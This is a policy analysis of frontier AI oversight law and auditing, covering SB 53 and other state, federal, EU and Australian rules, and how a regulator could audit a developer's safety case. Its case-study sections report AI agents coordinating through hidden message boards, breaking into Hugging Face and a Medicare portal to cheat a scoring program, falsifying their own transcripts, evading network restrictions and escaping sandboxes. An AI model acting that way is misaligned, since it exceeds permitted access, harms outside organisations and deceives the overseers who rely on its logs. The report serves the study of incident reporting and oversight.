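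All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The office receives both in confidence. It must review the incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to request the evidence behind them, visit the developer, test the model or stop its use.

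Under SB 53, a developer may black out trade secrets and security details in its published documents if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. The law does not give any official the right to ask for the full version.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. A lawsuit would help the state obtain evidence, but the Attorney General first needs a reason to sue, which may have to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who manage these risks if they report a violation, or a serious danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

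The fine is at most $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost contracts, a single maximum fine would be far too small to make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the state were certain to discover the omission. Damage to the company's reputation might still deter it from hiding the incident. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

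When SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the enacted law "foundational but limited".

SB 813, one of two laws from September 2026 that deal with outside auditors, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit, because a court can treat one as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused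 by the model.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California is therefore preparing to vet frontier developers' auditors before it requires the developers to be audited.

### New York and Illinois

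New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

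New York gave its regulator more discretion than California did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad authority to make and enforce rules. It is unclear whether the office could use its rules to obtain a developer's internal records or access to a model.

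Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year under SB 315, signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start a year later. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

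This audit covers two of an inspector's four questions, whether the framework exists and whether the developer follows it. It may not show whether the framework is any good. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, but asks only ten easy questions. The auditor could confirm that the developer asked all ten and report full compliance. Cooley expects auditors to examine judgements about model safety as well, but the audit duties it lists concern compliance and controls. Its summary mentions no power for the state itself to inspect a developer or test a model.

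### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
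- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

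Many serious events fall outside this definition. The table compares it with the wider one in the draft federal bill and with the incidents that signatories of the EU Code must report. The examples are hypothetical.

| Event | California | Federal draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes, within 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and nobody is hurt | Only if the model deceived the developer | Yes | Only if it causes a listed harm |
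| A model's cyberattack seriously disrupts a power grid, with $100 million in damage and no injuries | Only if the model deceived the developer | Only if it did so or the developer lost control | Yes, within 2 days |
| A model helps a user to poison one person, who dies | No | No | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model deceives its monitors in a test designed to provoke this | No | No | Only if it causes a listed harm |

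Where the table reads "only if the model deceived the developer", the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that an event does not qualify, the Office of Emergency Services may never learn of it. SB 53 also does not require developers to log smaller incidents and near misses, so an inspector who did gain access might find nothing to compare with the official reports.

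The parts of New York's definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* closely follow California's. The reporting deadlines differ more. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation.

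After the first report of an incident, the EU Code requires a signatory to send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that gives the root cause and the chain of events. American pipeline investigators wanted similar detail on accident forms.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. The model may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. It can also do harm during internal use, for instance by evading the systems that monitor it, and SB 53 requires large developers to cover this danger in their frameworks.

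SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, and it requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it. If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it across the company and releases it in September, the report is due in September. If the developer never releases the model, no report is due.

The quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services are meant to cover such models, but they have three weaknesses. The developer can propose a different reasonable schedule. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, so the summary depends on how thoroughly the company studied its own model. And the office can't ask for the assessment itself. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but does not define "extensively".

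In Europe the gap has a different cause. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exception covers a model that only helps its own researchers. The Commission's guidelines envisage requests for access throughout a model's lifecycle, which may help the Commission get access to a model that is later released. The developer's argument is stronger for a model it never intends to sell.

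### Proposals for stronger powers

The strongest American proposal is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the draft dated 22 July, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

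The verifier could see unredacted records and the developer's systems, and speak to the developer's staff. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. It would have to disclose any material limit on its access. The department could order an extra assessment to check earlier findings.

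The draft would also largely close the gap for internal deployment, because the verifier's work would cover models the developer uses only internally. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so in the earlier example the maximum fine would match the $20 million in lost contracts after 20 days.

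One difficulty is the standard the verifier would apply. Under the draft, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be an advance on pipeline inspection, where inspectors had no agreed limit on risk. But two competent verifiers could value a model's future benefits very differently, and a developer could then look for one who is optimistic about those benefits.

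The White House Accord, an agreement between the US administration and leading AI companies, is voluntary, so it creates none of the five powers.

Other governments are considering compulsory rules. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report addresses regulators' lack of access and verification powers but does not itself create those powers.

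Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for a new regulator of frontier AI. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, quickly notify the government of incidents, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement came without draft legislation. The announcement leaves open which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident and how much access evaluators will get.

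The announcement accompanied a review of how OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what the developer or user intended) and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. Such rules could cover events that California's definition leaves out. The review also recommended exploring limits on using incident reports as evidence against the companies that file them. American pilots have a similar protection when they report their mistakes.

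### More verification or lighter rules?

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that the law should let AI companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, but that government should be able to check the results. It argues that checking matters more now because risks that were once hypothetical have become real. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

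Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as an example of "trust but verify". The statute supports trust better than verification, because it gives officials reports to read but no means of checking them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their contributors come from several sides of the debate. Two have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

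Supporters of lighter rules argue that governments know too little to write good ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence through transparency "without freezing a technology" of great economic and scientific value. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to audits, opposing AB 1405 as premature because the field lacks objective standards. She warned that a register of auditors without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. Her warning is a good reason not to treat a registered auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to deny officials access to the evidence.

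Compulsory audits could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms, but they also exempt a small firm that trains a dangerous model, a possibility noted in SB 53. The federal draft is meant to cover some of these firms by combining a low revenue threshold with a high threshold for AI spending.

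Developers also worry about trade secrets, and a regulator that holds details of a model's weaknesses would be a target for thieves. The federal draft would let a developer require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. This would address much of the concern about secrets, but not the fear of lawsuits. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. A developer that expects this may record less about its own risks, as companies in older industries did.

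A government that prefers to wait for more evidence still needs evidence it can interpret. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists none, developers may have had no serious incidents, had some that fell outside the legal definition, or failed to report those that qualified. The office could tell which by examining developers' internal records, but SB 53 does not let it demand them.

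## What have outside checks of AI developers found so far?

California officials cannot demand a developer's internal records. In the summer of 2026, however, three outside researchers read part of OpenAI's records after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps on its own. The researchers worked out much of what the agents had done and why. They did not examine why OpenAI's staff had not acted on earlier warnings, because the agreed terms excluded that question. In the other cases known so far, outsiders have relied mostly on the developer's own account.

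### Warnings before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that includes what its systems and staff had detected before the break-in.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
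|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal software store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
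| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the first security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

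The failure resembles the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where people who saw the rust did not know what it meant. Responders at OpenAI knew about the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the software store without dealing with the agents' habit of working together. On 8 July the agents built a new message board in the rebuilt store.

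The decision of 27 June may look worse in hindsight than it was. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests two days after the discovery of 5 July is harder to excuse. An unauthorised administrator inside the company's own systems is a clear breach of a limit, like JPMorgan's breach of its risk limit.

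### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after a break-in on its own systems, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August.

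This was an unplanned case of reconciliation, the method used to find unlogged injuries in insurance claims. Hugging Face kept its records for its own purposes, so they were independent of OpenAI's. The match came about ten weeks after the first message on the agents' board. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have traced it from the stolen keys, but would have had no second record to confirm what had happened.

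### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they estimate that it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models.

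On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

The plan was for two days on site. During the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is useful for following the attack but may leave out agents that only exchanged messages. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Excluding duplicates, the team had about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with 1.2 million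 entries from the board.

Wijk and colleagues say they substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. An auditor limited to a fixed two-day visit would have had to publish the first version.

They also tested whether their records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of what those agents did there. This is a better check than inspectors made of PG&E's pipe database, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

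With this access, the team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task they could not complete by the permitted route, and were looking for a way to cheat the program that would score them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

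### Logs that the agents had altered

In some of the transcripts, the agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

In older industries, clerks miscopied records or managers falsified them. Here the system under investigation wrote false entries itself, and OpenAI's staff may not have known. In the cases the team saw, the false entries were aimed at the scoring program rather than people. But an investigator reads the same transcripts, so the entries could also mislead an audit. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a second log that the agents cannot reach, which an auditor can compare with the first.

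The transcripts were also difficult to review because many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Another developer's model might have been safer, although it could still have misread the transcripts in the same way.

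### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The messages from May were therefore out of scope. The investigation also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the changes OpenAI planned to make. The team did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

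OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public. The investigators could say whether an important omission remained, and they reported one about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They could not run that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either.

The two reports of 26 August therefore do not confirm each other. OpenAI drew on the outside team's work, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The account of missed alerts in the table above is OpenAI's own. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it had been hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but the outside team's review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

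One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the discussion forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB. The comparison is fair on scope, because after San Bruno the NTSB examined the pipe, PG&E's records and the inspectors who had missed the problem, and PG&E did not choose the questions. But OpenAI gave more access to raw evidence than its critics suggest. Wijk and colleagues praised the staff's openness and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

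According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry into causes and remedies could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can supply basic facts sooner. The narrower inquiry is therefore useful, but the danger is that nobody carries out the full one.

OpenAI wrote in August that its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The remedies were tested on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and engineers took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.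 Detection had improved greatly since May, when agents used a message board for weeks, but an outside check that tested only the alarm would have missed the shutdown failure.

### What the authorities learned

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not count as a loss of control under the state's law.

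The law's clause on deception may have applied to the altered transcripts. The officials' view is defensible because the agents were apparently trying to mislead a scoring program, but a regulator would need to read the transcripts to be sure.

OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that European rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry. The investigation by METR and Redwood was voluntary on both sides.

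GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The administrator break-in of 5 July would be a good candidate for such a report, because a regulator could have received it six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, the regulator might not have understood the break-in any better than OpenAI did.

It also recommends rules on which data developers must keep. The Hugging Face investigation shows the need for such rules, because the transcripts lacked times for individual actions and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The outside team had to make its own estimates before it could put events in order. Other recommendations include independent investigation of serious incidents, some legal protection for early and candid reports, and follow-up checks that developers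 make the repairs they promise.

### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public spending on medicines and health care, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It copied internal files and non-public health statistics. Services Australia, which runs the portal, apparently learned of this only when OpenAI wrote to it in September.

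Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that the minister released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew, but had not told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
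| Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach by searching back through what it described as billions of agent runs, so the first delay was a detection problem that a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced. The second delay came after detection. For four weeks, OpenAI had a record of its agent entering a government system, while the government had no such record.

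OpenAI then wrote to an address for members of the public to report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later. A regulator with its own reporting channel could probably have removed most of this last delay, but it was the shortest of the three.

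OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, and it offered supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the weakness, which showed that the agent could have got in as OpenAI described, but not what it had taken. To establish that, somebody would have to compare OpenAI's transcript with the portal's own logs, if those logs were detailed enough.

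Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

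The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its November review and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, Piper Alderman notes.

A later breach suggests that OpenAI could report much faster. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and gets an alert if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another intrusion. The state's premier had said an agent got into a research database of its crime statistics office. By then the public, parliament and the press were watching OpenAI, so the quick report may be weak evidence of how it would behave under less scrutiny.

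### Anthropic's breaches and the backlog

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to Axios, Anthropic had given the models internet access by mistake, and they did not break out of a sandbox.

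About three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the public disclosure. The mistake was in the set-up, so an outsider who compared the test plan with the actual network settings could have found it before any model did harm. That check is simpler than reading a thousand transcripts and similar to comparing a pipe with its database entry.

At the same Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar intrusion into Australian sites. An Australian agency could contradict this if it had spotted an intruder in its own logs and traced the intruder to an Anthropic model. An agency that had missed an intrusion, as Services Australia apparently did, would have nothing to compare with Anthropic's result.

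Far more events await review. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem, such as trying to get past a safeguard or avoid monitoring. Some attempts failed, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

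The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the companies searched. A developer that flags 2% of 500,000 tests will have 10,000 incidents, even if none is serious. Mills gives one published rate, from a set of tests in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had designed those tasks to be solvable only by escaping, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use.

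OpenAI had published far fewer cases. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that on 16 September the company described six in which models had, for instance, covered up mistakes or invented data, and promised to investigate and report such behaviour in future. Publishing six cases is compatible with having tens of thousands under review, since most of the rest may be trivial. But outsiders cannot tell whether the six were the worst, the most typical or the easiest to explain.

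The backlog would also overwhelm most regulators. If it contained 20,000 incidents and an expert needed an hour for each, one person would take about eleven years to read them all. A random sample is more practical. If a regulator read 300 and found none that was serious, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the total, or 200 incidents, could still be serious. As with pipe records, the regulator would also need a targeted search, here for any run in which a model reached an outside computer.

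Mills reports that Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see an alert like the one on 27 June when it arrived, instead of a month after the damage. They would need permission to pursue every lead from it, which the investigators at OpenAI did not have, and someone outside the company to report to.

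### Who found what

| Event | Who found it | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI then identified its own agents | Both companies announced it |
| Agents' tampering with their transcripts | METR and Redwood documented it from OpenAI's records | They published it, after OpenAI's review of the text |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI, about eight weeks later | OpenAI emailed the agency, and the prime minister announced it |
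| Breach in New South Wales | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI told the state, within 48 hours by its own account |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Anthropic reported them itself | Anthropic announced them |

No regulator discovered any of these events. GovAI says that government evaluators, independent researchers, developers and the companies that agents had breached brought some recent AI incidents to light. It sees regulators' dependence on such sources as a sign that reporting rules have important gaps. But these cases are weak evidence about how well regulators can read developers' logs, because no regulator had access to the logs.

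The developers found most of the events in the table, perhaps partly because an outsider who sees an intrusion often cannot tell that an AI agent was behind it. If the developer overlooks a break-in and the victim blames human hackers, nobody will record it as an AI incident. More reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, which GovAI has proposed, would help. A regulator could then collect reports of unexplained intrusions from victims and ask each developer to search its logs for the same addresses and dates, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did by accident on 20 July.

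## How could a regulator audit an AI developer's safety case?

For a regulator with the power to demand a frontier AI developer's internal records, a good place to start is the developer's safety case, which sets out why the company thinks a model is safe enough to train or use. An auditor can take one claim from it and trace the evidence back to individual log entries, as an inspector could have checked PG&E's database against the pipe itself. Older industries have methods for most of these steps, but the methods are weaker for AI because developers replace their models every few months, some models can recognise a test, and few experts are independent of the developers.

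### What an AI safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted these explanations into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even without those controls, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so developers have to rely more on the others.

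Whichever kind it uses, a safety case combines claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. The example below is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unauthorised actions by our internal agents are detected and logged |
| Argument | A monitor checks every action, catches nearly all the unauthorised ones and records each in a log |
| Evidence | Test results for the monitor, past alerts, the settings of the system that stores the log |
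| Assumptions | Every agent runs under the monitor, and no agent can alter the log |

The auditor should focus much of their attention on the safety case's assumptions, because if one fails, the claim can be false even when the evidence is accurate. For instance, a safety case might assume that agents don't falsify their own transcripts, but OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

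Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a safety case should include evidence about three safeguards: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that keeps agents away from outside computers, and live monitoring. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review that follows. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors should get enough access to verify the case, and the company should have a plan to pause the affected runs if a new problem invalidates it.

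A safety case made for one setting may not hold in another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context". OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Defining the claim

An auditor could not test the invented claim as it stands, because "internal agents" might mean every agent the company runs or only those that employees use for everyday work. OpenAI has set this sort of boundary differently at different times. In May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal use only "in some cases". In August, its monitoring rule applied to training and tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts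 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A test of an agent built on an older model might run unmonitored without contradicting any of these statements.

Developers have a financial reason to limit which activity they monitor. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

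"Unauthorised" is equally hard to define. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The disclosure framework OpenAI published that September is broader, covering unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, whether or not they cause harm, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports.

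The auditor might therefore rewrite the claim like this:

*From July to September, whenever any agent run by the company used an account, computer or network outside its written permissions, the monitor alerted a person within 30 minutes, and an entry appeared in the incident log within a day.*

An auditor can disprove this version by finding a single counterexample. To allow for occasional failures, the developer would have to state a rate, such as 99 in 100.

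A common objection is that AI has no agreed standard to audit against. Pipeline inspectors had no set limit on acceptable risk either, but they had an industry list of nine threats and physical units for pressure and wall thickness. AI developers have no shared measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI has proposed basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

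OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A regulator can audit the logging claim before such standards exist by writing one definition of an unauthorised action and applying it to every developer. This would also make the developers' logs comparable.

### Tracing the evidence

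The auditor next traces individual events through the records in both directions. She starts with an entry in the incident log and works back to the alert, the agent's transcript, the network records and the employee who handled the incident, to check whether the entry is true. Then she starts with a raw network record of an agent contacting a forbidden computer and works forward to the log, which can reveal an incident that nobody logged.

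The auditor also has to check who could have changed the records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. The auditor can test this by asking an administrator to alter an old entry while she watches. But write-once storage does not help if the agent falsified a record before it was stored, so she still needs a second log that the agent could not reach.

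Developers object that this much access creates a risk of theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure of secrets, compromised passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. The study drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators, not regulators, but some of these risks would also apply to regulators.

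The study distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests to a model and read its replies. With grey-box access, she also sees some of its internal signals. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the documents on its development. An auditor can check much of the logging claim without any of these, because she is mainly checking logs, permissions and the monitor. Most of her work therefore doesn't require access to the weights, which are the most valuable thing a thief could take.

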